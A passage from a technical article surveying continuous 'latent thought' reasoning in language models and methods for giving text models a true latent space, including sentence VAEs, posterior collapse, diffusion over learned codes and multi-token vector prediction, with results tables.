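u′ = tanh( (b + L·u) / 2 )

L is half the difference between the model's log-odds of A over B after pure A and after pure B, and b is the average of the two log-odds. When b = 0, the slope at an even mixture is L/2, so a small lead grows if L is above 2 and shrinks if L is below 2. With L = 4, a mixture that starts with 55% of A goes to 60%, 69%, 82%, 93% and 97% in five steps. With L = 1, five steps bring 55% down to 50.2% and 45% up to 49.8%, so it becomes hard to tell which token started ahead. In Backour's measurements on Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, L was mostly above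 2, the range in which a small initial lead grows until one token dominates.

Preserving the weights exactly is a strict standard, since a model should change them when it receives relevant information. But when b = 0, which token wins depends only on which one was ahead at the start.

### Learned projections and supervised vectors

Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, train a small network, HybridLink, to convert final states into inputs:

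next input = h_t + W₂ · σ(W₁ · h_t)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and σ is an activation function. The first phase freezes the language model and trains the link to produce the embedding of the next token in a written solution. The second phase trains the model and the link together on sequences that contain the link's own outputs.

Without the second phase, Qwen3-14B had a trained link but no practice on the link's outputs, and it solved 73.8% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. With the second phase, it solved 84.2%, about the same as a version trained on written reasoning (83.8%). Besides a projection into the right region, the model therefore needs to learn to work with the small errors that the projection leaves.

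Other researchers supervise what the vectors contain. Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CoLT*, report that unsupervised vectors easily become meaningless and make training unstable. They add a smaller language model that receives the vector h_k and has to write the next step of reasoning, r_{k+1}, with the loss

−ln p(r_{k+1} | h_k)

The gradient passes through the small model into the vector, so the vector has to carry enough information to produce that step. A second loss aligns the vectors with the small model's hidden states on written reasoning, and a third makes each vector predictable from the previous one. The small model is discarded after training. The system for images and text answered about ten times faster than one with written reasoning and used as few as three vectors.

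CODI, an earlier method, trains a model to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in text. In both CODI and *CoLT*, the vectors get their meaning from the training loss. The small model in *CoLT* resembles an autoencoder's decoder, except that it produces the next step instead of the input.

### What continuous thoughts can do in principle

The strongest argument for holding several branches in one vector is a proof by Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*. It concerns graph reachability, the task of finding which of two candidate nodes one can reach from a starting node by following arrows. The puzzle about Rex is an example. Zhu and colleagues chose the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that, after c continuous thoughts, the vector is

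t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v

where V_c is the set of nodes within c arrows of the start and u_v is the embedding of node v. The first layer collects the two ends of each arrow at one position. In the second, the current vector attends to every arrow that starts in V_c and adds the nodes at their far ends.

When the start node is "dax", the first thought contains "dax", "wug" and "zug", and the second also contains "blicket". The construction's embeddings are perpendicular unit vectors, so the second thought has a dot product of ½ with "blicket" and 0 with "gorple", which gives the answer. If the longest shortest path in the graph has D arrows, D thoughts are enough. The best known method with written tokens and a fixed number of layers needs on the order of n² steps for n nodes, but nobody has proved that written reasoning can't do better.

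Perpendicular embeddings require many dimensions. The construction reserves three blocks of coordinates, each at least as long as the vocabulary. For the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3, that would take more than 384,000 dimensions, and the smallest Llama 3 has 4,096. Nearly perpendicular embeddings might work in fewer dimensions, but nodes would interfere with each other. Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model on the task, and its vectors came to hold several branches, even though the training data showed only the best path.

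*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) treats a problem as a network of small operations. Written reasoning can carry out the operations one at a time, so the number of steps grows with the size of the network. Continuous thoughts can carry out all the operations at the same depth together. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions but only ten rounds, so ten continuous thoughts would be enough for a sufficiently large model. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, some problems can be solved with a given small number of continuous thoughts but not with the same number of written steps.

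Written reasoning has the advantage on tasks that require randomness. The software samples tokens at random, so a model can use repeated trials to estimate quantities such as the number of valid colourings of a graph. The prompt fully determines Coconut's vectors, so repeated trials would all give the same result, though a model with an explicit prior over its thought vectors could sample them at random. These theorems show that weights with these abilities exist, but not that training will find them.

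### Do trained models use the vectors?

If a model keeps its reasoning in the vectors, removing them or replacing them with vectors from another problem should ruin its answers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed them from pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut and from small models trained from scratch with a variant of it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped them between questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, replaced a chess-playing model's vectors with one fixed vector, the average of vectors from 30 other positions. The table also includes a swap test on the agent built with HybridLink.

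| Model and task | Change to the vectors | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, ProsQA (Rizvi-Martel and colleagues) | Removed | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Two-layer model from scratch, simplified ProsQA (Rizvi-Martel and colleagues) | Removed | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU (Zhang and colleagues) | Swapped between questions | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, legal chess moves (Kshirsagar) | One fixed vector | 58% | 58% |
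| Qwen3-8B with HybridLink, MATH500 (Zou and colleagues) | Taken from another problem | 84.6% | 44.8% |

In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer was already the most probable candidate before the first thought and remained so throughout. The model had learned to solve the puzzle in a single pass, which explains why pause tokens had worked almost as well in the original experiments. In the models trained from scratch, the next correct node was the most probable at each step while its neighbours kept some probability, much as the proof suggests. Part of these models' drop in accuracy may be due to unfamiliar input, since they had always had vectors in training and 13.8% is worse than guessing between two answers.

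Width mattered more than depth in the models trained from scratch. With about 15 million parameters each, a model with two layers and 768 dimensions scored 96.0%, and one with 12 layers and 320 dimensions scored 72.4%. Models with 64 dimensions or fewer never exceeded 68.3%. The vocabulary had only 40 tokens, so the hand-built construction would fit into 768 dimensions but not into 64.

The swap test on MMLU is less conclusive than it looks. When Zhang and colleagues swapped written reasoning between questions, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%, so the model did rely on that reasoning. But they had trained the models on logic puzzles, and many MMLU questions test knowledge that needs no intermediate steps, so the vectors may have held nothing useful for answering them.

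In the chess study, Kshirsagar tested whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, makes the model depend more on its vectors. He trained Qwen3-14B to replace two of five written sections of analysis with four vectors, then rewarded legal and strong moves. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 58%, and by exactly the same amount with the fixed vector in their place. Random vectors of the usual length also made no significant difference. The improvement therefore came from the trained weights, not from what the vectors encoded about the board.

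However, this model still wrote the other three sections in words, so it could work out what it needed there. It also chose the best move only 9–10% of the time at every stage, which Kshirsagar considers close to the rate for a random legal move. Because it reasoned so little about chess, it had little to store in its vectors.

When Kshirsagar set the vectors to zero in the chess study, legal moves fell to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it, although removing the vectors altogether caused a drop of only a few points. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, also used zeros to test Coconut and CODI models. In several models, zeroing one of six vectors changed 10–20% or more of the answers on GSM8K, but mostly fewer than 10% on questions about everyday knowledge. This difference fits the original finding that the vectors help with arithmetic.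 Given the chess result, however, some answers may have changed because of the zeros themselves rather than because information was lost.

*Formalizing Latent Thoughts* reports a similar weakness across 23 tasks. The vectors it examined reliably showed which kind of task a model was working on but could not distinguish two questions of the same kind.

The agent with HybridLink is the clearest exception among the large pretrained models. Giving it vectors from another problem nearly halved its accuracy, whereas preventing it from using any vectors reduced accuracy only to 80.4%, so the model was clearly using their contents. But replacing each vector with the embedding of the nearest token, rescaled to the same length, left accuracy at 82.6%. An ordinary token could therefore have carried most of the information the vectors contributed, which is unsurprising because the link learned to imitate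 token embeddings.

### Where things stand in late 2026

In October 2026, Zou and colleagues wrote that current agents, including those built on leading models, still reason in text. Developers of closed models don't publish all their design details, so outsiders can't rule out that some of these models feed hidden states back as input. Text is practical because people can read it and tools such as search engines and code interpreters accept it.

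Reinforcement learning is also hard to apply to these models, because the usual algorithms raise or lower the probabilities of sampled tokens, and a continuous thought isn't sampled and has no probability. Kshirsagar cites two groups that found no significant gain from reinforcement learning on such models. Zou and colleagues avoid the problem by recording the vectors from each attempt, replaying them unchanged, and updating only the probabilities of the written tokens.

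With this training, the eight-billion-parameter agent scored 84.6% on MATH500, compared with 82.8% for the best version that reasoned only in text. That gap is smaller than the roughly three points by which scores typically varied between runs on the mathematics tests. The gap was larger on GAIA, a test of tasks that require tools, where the agent scored 43.7% and the text-only version 38.8%. The agents also took 35–54% fewer steps, depending on model size. Since each vector replaces roughly one token, much of this saving probably comes from shorter reasoning rather than from fitting more information into each vector.

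### A space already there, or an interface made by training?

If a pretrained model improved when its hidden states were fed back without further training, that would be the best evidence that pretrained models already have a usable space of thoughts. The agents that exchange their caches come closest, but nobody has separated the effect of the fed-back states from the effect of the caches. In the other systems, the benefit depended on training the model to use fed-back states. Coconut without its training stages did no better than a model that answered immediately, and HybridLink needed a second phase of training on the link's outputs.

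The successes are therefore better evidence of an interface made by training. Pretraining supplies informative final states and layers that can process token embeddings, and further training teaches the model to connect the two. The residual stream still isn't a latent space in the strict sense, because the vectors don't represent the whole input (the question stays in the cache) and none of these methods trains the model to accept arbitrary points around each vector. When Zou and colleagues added random noise half as long as the vectors, their eight-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 84.6% to 72.6%.

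## What would give a language model a latent space in the strict sense?

A language model has a latent space in the strict sense only if its developers train it to have one. This requires codes that each represent a whole stretch of text, a distribution from which to draw new codes, a limit on what a code can hold, and a decoder trained on slightly displaced codes. Researchers have built such models since 2015. The task is harder with text than with images because a network that predicts each word from the words before it can do well without any code, and training then tends to produce codes that carry no information about the text.

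### A sentence autoencoder from 2015

Before transformers existed, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) built a VAE for sentences in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. Its encoder and decoder were LSTMs, recurrent networks that process one word at a time and update a running vector at each step. The encoder mapped each sentence to a Gaussian distribution over codes, the prior was N(0, I), and the decoder generated a sentence from a single sampled code.

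In a conventional sentence autoencoder, one point on the line between "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal" decoded to "horses are to buy any groceries", and the other points were not much better. In the VAE, a path from "i want to talk to you" passed through "i want to be with you" and ended with a sentence about a woman who didn't want to be with a man. Every sentence on the way was grammatical. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) reports the same contrast.

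The codes held less information than these examples suggest. When Bowman and colleagues encoded "we looked out at the setting sun" and decoded the mean of the resulting distribution, they got "they were laughing at the same time", which has the same number of words but a different meaning. They found that the codes mostly recorded syntax, such as length and parts of speech, along with some information about topic. Sentences with opposite sentiment, such as "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile", could have similar codes. The space was probably smooth in part because the codes recorded so little about each sentence.

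### Posterior collapse

Getting even this much information into the codes was difficult. Most training runs ended in posterior collapse, in which the encoder's distribution for every input became identical to the prior, the KL term fell to zero, and the decoder worked as an ordinary language model.

A small example shows why a decoder can end up ignoring the code. Suppose half the training sentences are "yes yes" and half are "no no". If the decoder sees the previous word, its loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on the first word and zero on the second. A code that identifies the sentence would remove that 0.69 nats but add at least as much to the KL term, so it can't lower the total loss. A Gaussian code would raise the total slightly, because a mixture of two distinct Gaussians can't match the prior exactly. If the decoder can't see the previous word, its loss is 0.69 nats on each word, and the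 same code can reduce that loss by more than it adds to the KL term.

The same holds for real text. The evidence lower bound can't exceed the log-probability of the text, and a decoder that predicted every word as well as possible from the previous ones would reach the best achievable value with an empty code. Early image VAEs avoided this problem because their decoders predicted each pixel separately, so only the code could coordinate the pixels. According to Bowman and colleagues, training makes the problem worse. At first the code is mostly noise, so the decoder learns to ignore it. Hardly any gradient then reaches the encoder, and the code never improves.

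They used two remedies. In KL annealing, the weight on the KL term starts at zero, so the encoder can store information without penalty, and rises gradually to one. Word dropout weakens the decoder by replacing some of the previous words with a placeholder during training, so the decoder needs the code to make up for the missing words. The table gives their results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, as losses in nats per sentence. The VAE's total includes its KL term.

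| Decoder | Loss without a code | Loss of the VAE | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the previous words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| Sees no previous words | 135 | 125 | 15 |

The average KL limits how much information the code can carry. Two nats are enough to choose among about seven equally likely options, which is very little for a sentence. Fifteen nats are enough to choose among about three million, but the decoder that used them was a much worse language model. Given codes drawn from the prior, a decoder trained with all the previous words wrote stock phrases such as "'no,' he said". Hiding a quarter of those words during training gave varied sentences, and hiding all of them gave ungrammatical ones.

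### Sentence VAEs built on transformers

*Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) starts from Optimus, which joins two pretrained transformers through a single code. BERT, which reads text in both directions, is the encoder, and GPT-2 is the decoder. GPT-2 receives the code as an extra memory, so it can generate a sentence from only the code and a start marker. Zhang also tests a version with a newer decoder, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and a trained prior.

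A transformer decoder predicts text better than an LSTM does, which increases the risk of collapse. *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation* (Kong, Zhao et al., 2025) reports severe collapse in a baseline VAE despite careful annealing. The paper attributes this to the encoder, a single network that must handle every text. Early in training, the distributions it produces are a poor match for the codes that would help the decoder, and the easiest way to reduce the loss is to shrink the KL term.

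The Latent Thought Model has no encoder. For each text, the training software directly fits a Gaussian distribution over latent codes. It adjusts the means and standard deviations by gradient descent, typically for 16 steps, to maximise the evidence lower bound for that text. It then makes one small update to the decoder's weights. The prior is N(0, I), and each code consists of 24 to 96 vectors in the main experiments. Each decoder layer attends to its own share of these vectors.

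The design also weakens the decoder by limiting it to the previous 256 tokens, so information from further back has to come through the code. Word dropout served the same purpose, but a short window leaves intact the nearby words, which matter most for grammar.

Kong and colleagues report a perplexity of 10.95 for their medium-sized model, compared with 11.5 for GPT-2 Large, which has about 15 times as many parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 11 is equivalent to choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. However, the software fits the vectors to the same text it then scores the model on, so the comparison is fair only if the score also includes the information in the vectors, which the KL term measures. Generating text from vectors drawn from the prior, N(0, I), tests the latent space more directly. The largest model generated text this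 way that was comparable to GPT-2 Large's in fluency and variety. The search for vectors takes a lot of compute because each of its 16 steps requires a forward and a backward pass through the decoder.

### Text diffusion in learned codes

Image generators avoid the fixed prior by training a diffusion model on an autoencoder's codes, and the same approach works for text. Earlier systems trained the encoder first, then froze it. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Meshchaninov, Shabalin et al., 2026) trains the encoder and the diffusion model together.

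Their model, LDLM, begins with the hidden states h of a frozen GPT-2, taken from the third-to-last layer. A trainable latent encoder turns them into codes z₀, and a latent decoder D has to recover the hidden states from noisy codes. A final network turns the recovered states into tokens. The loss is

‖ẑ(z_t, t) − z₀‖² + ‖h − D(z₀ + σε)‖² − ln p(text)

where ẑ is the diffusion model's estimate of the clean codes. The last term trains only the network that produces tokens and leaves the codes alone.

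The other two terms oppose each other, as the two terms of a VAE's loss do. The diffusion term shrinks the codes, because the diffusion model could predict them perfectly if they were all the same point. The reconstruction term spreads them out, because the decoder has to tell them apart despite the noise. Without the diffusion term, the encoder could make the codes so large that the noise would have little effect. When the diffusion term affected the encoder from the first step of training, the codes shrank before they held anything useful, and the generated text was poor.

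The table shows how the amount of decoder noise affected the generated text. Generative perplexity is the perplexity that another model, here GPT-2 Large, assigns to the text, so fluent text scores low. Mauve compares the distributions of generated and real text on a scale up to 100.

| Decoder noise σ | Generative perplexity | Mauve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 702 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 289 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 98.5 | 81.7 |
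| 2 | 74.2 | 87.3 |
| 3 | 66.3 | 89.1 |
| 4 | 38.1 | 0.4 |
| Real text | 25.7 | 100 |

Noise made the codes usable up to σ = 3. At σ = 4, the decoder could no longer recover the hidden states, and the model produced repetitive text. GPT-2 Large assigns high probability to such text, so low perplexity does not always indicate good text.

Training the decoder to rebuild hidden states rather than tokens also mattered. Replacing the squared error with a token loss lowered Mauve from 81.7 to 15.1 (both at σ = 1). Meshchaninov and colleagues explain that identifying the exact token requires well-separated codes. Under squared error, two texts with similar hidden states can have overlapping codes, because the average of their states is still close to both. Overlapping clouds also made the transition gradual in the two-point VAE.

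### Four code spaces compared

Meshchaninov and colleagues then tested interpolation in four code spaces built on the same frozen GPT-2. They took 100 random pairs of 128-token texts and moved in a straight line from one text's codes to the other's, changing every position at once. They decoded 101 evenly spaced points on each path without using the diffusion model, always choosing the most probable token, and averaged the generative perplexity at each point over the pairs. In all four spaces, perplexity was about the same at both ends of the path, because every decoder could reconstruct real texts, and higher in between.

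The table sets the outcome beside the quality of new texts generated by a diffusion model in each space.

| Codes | Interpolation | Generative perplexity of new texts | Mauve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's hidden states, as in an earlier system called TEncDM | Roughest | 150 | 36.6 |
| Latent encoder trained with noise, then frozen | Noticeably smoother | 152 | 34.0 |
| Encoder trained with masking and noise, as in an earlier system called COSMOS | Slightly smoother still | 98.5 | 53.4 |
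| LDLM, trained jointly | Smoothest, with a peak about three times lower than the frozen encoder's | 66.3 | 89.1 |

The comparison between LDLM and the frozen encoder is the most informative, because they differ only in whether the diffusion loss can change the encoder. Letting the loss change the encoder lowered the peak threefold. The first row is the most relevant to ordinary language models. GPT-2's own hidden states gave the least fluent text between real inputs, even with a decoder trained for them. That decoder is a separate network, so the result doesn't measure how GPT-2's remaining layers would respond.

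Low perplexity along a path shows that the decoded text is fluent, but not that it is intermediate in meaning. A decoder that returned the first text up to the midpoint and the second text after it would score nearly perfectly. Smoothness by this measure also doesn't guarantee good generation, since the frozen encoder's space was much smoother than the raw hidden states, but the new texts generated from it were no better.

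LDLM generated text 2 to 13 times faster than competing diffusion language models, with a better balance of fluency and variety. The experiments did not include ordinary language models of similar size. LDLM's codes are large, with 768 numbers for each token, so the bottleneck comes from the noise and the diffusion loss.

### Frozen features as codes

*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, described earlier, shows that an encoder does not have to be trained for generation. Its encoder is a frozen image-recognition network, and its decoder learns from that network's features with noise added. The noise is needed because a diffusion model never produces exactly the features of a real image, and a decoder trained only on exact features may fail on small errors. The diffusion model supplies the prior, and training with noise makes the decoder reliable around each code.

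*Generative modelling in latent space* argues that learning a good representation and learning to decode it are separate tasks, and that choices that help one may harm the other.

The counterpart for text is a frozen language model with a decoder and a diffusion model trained on its hidden states, as in the first row of the table above. Its Mauve score is 36.6, far better than the 1.6 that Meshchaninov and colleagues obtained with GPT-2's token embeddings, so hidden states are a good starting point. The Generative Latent Prior also adds a prior to an already trained model, but only for single positions. In text, however, reshaping the states for the diffusion model more than doubled the score.

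### One vector for several tokens

Other models keep left-to-right generation but predict a vector that stands for several tokens. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compresses each group of four tokens into one vector, so its model, CALM, needs a quarter as many generation steps.

A plain autoencoder needed only ten numbers to reconstruct four tokens with more than 99.9% accuracy. But Shao and colleagues found it practically impossible to train a language model on these codes, because a tiny error in a predicted code could decode to unrelated tokens. To fix this, they enlarged the code to 128 numbers and added a KL term with a weight of 0.001. During training, they also hid 15% of the input tokens and set 15% of the code's numbers to zero. The encoder then mapped each group of four tokens to a cloud of codes with a standard deviation of about 0.3,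 and the decoder still recovered more than 99.9% of the tokens from these noisy codes.

Some coordinates initially collapsed to pure noise, which disrupted the language model that had to predict them. The remedy was a floor in the KL term:

Σ max(0.5, KL_i)

Here KL_i is the KL divergence for coordinate i. Reducing it below 0.5 nats doesn't lower the loss any further, so removing all information from a coordinate has no advantage over keeping 0.5 nats.

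CALM's KL term does not make N(0, I) a usable prior. With σ at 0.3, each coordinate has a KL of at least 0.75 nats, so the 128 coordinates together have at least 96. Four tokens from CALM's Llama 3 vocabulary carry at most 68 bits, or 47 nats. By Hoffman and Johnson's identity, the remaining 49 nats or more are mismatch between the distribution of codes and N(0, I), so random draws would almost certainly miss the region of real codes. The transformer serves as the prior instead, generating each code from the previous ones.

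A softmax can't list the possible vectors, so a small network attached to the transformer produces random samples instead. Its training maximises the energy score

E‖z′ − z″‖ − 2 · E‖z − y‖

where z, z′ and z″ are independent samples and y is the correct code. The second part rewards samples close to y. The first rewards variety, so the network can't do best by always producing the average of several plausible codes, which might decode to nothing sensible.

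CALM's largest version scored 8.53 on a measure based on generated samples, close to an ordinary transformer's 8.98 (higher is better). It used 37% less computation per generated token but only 13% less in training, and it had more than twice as many parameters.

*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) introduces models that predict the code of a whole sentence. The codes come from SONAR, an existing encoder and decoder for 200 languages. SONAR averages the encoder's outputs over all positions into one vector of 1,024 numbers (*How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?*, 2024). According to *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (2025), its training combines translation, reconstruction of corrupted sentences, and a squared-error loss. The squared-error loss pulls translations of the same sentence towards the same code.

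InfoQ (2025) reports that Meta's seven-billion-parameter version did better than Llama-3.1-8B on a summarisation test, though Meta acknowledged "a long path" to the performance of leading models. Shao and colleagues call SONAR's autoencoder fragile, which is plausible because the training just described corrupts sentences, not codes. *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sentence codes but passes each predicted code through SONAR's frozen decoder and trains on the resulting token probabilities. Errors that change the text then count more than errors that don't, and the model no longer needs a diffusion sampler.

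| Design | What a code covers | Prior | Main bottleneck | Decoder training around each code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence VAE | A sentence | N(0, I) or a trained prior | KL term and size | Noise |
| Latent Thought Model | A text, in several vectors | N(0, I) | KL term | Noise |
| LDLM | A text, in one vector per token | Diffusion model | Noise and diffusion loss | Strong noise |
| CALM | Four tokens | Transformer over earlier codes | Size and noise | Noise and dropout |
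| Large Concept Model | A sentence | Model over earlier codes | Size | Indirect, through corrupted sentences |

### The price of smoothness, and its limits

Tolerance to errors requires redundancy, so CALM's code for the same four tokens grew from 10 numbers to 128. *Generative modelling in latent space* describes this as a trade-off between compression, accuracy and how easily another model can learn the codes. A file compressed as tightly as possible has almost no regularities left to learn, and a small change in the original can alter much of the compressed version. At the other extreme, codes are easiest to learn when they contain no information, as in posterior collapse.

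Text can't be compressed as much as images without noticeable loss. An image autoencoder can discard the exact position of every blade of grass without anyone noticing. Claude Shannon estimated that English is about 50% redundant, whereas images can shrink by several orders of magnitude with little visible loss. A text code that drops details soon changes the meaning, as happened with the sentence about the setting sun.

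A smooth space also needn't have separate directions for separate properties, because the prior N(0, I) favours no set of axes. Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, tested this with a transformer VAE trained on about 800,000 molecules written as strings. Moving along a single direction steadily raised some chemical properties of the decoded molecules, such as polar surface area. But the codes also strongly reflected string length, which made other properties look better organised than they were. A linear probe explained 98% of the variance in the number of heavy atoms, but only 66% of the variance that string length and similar features did not predict.

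For some properties, no single direction worked. A linear probe explained 9% of the variance in the number of atoms that join two rings at a single point, while a nonlinear probe explained 63%. The codes contained the information, but the direction that changes that number depends on the molecule. Extra supervision can help. In experiments with Optimus, Zhang found that training with labels for semantic roles, such as who performs an action, separated those roles better in the code space.
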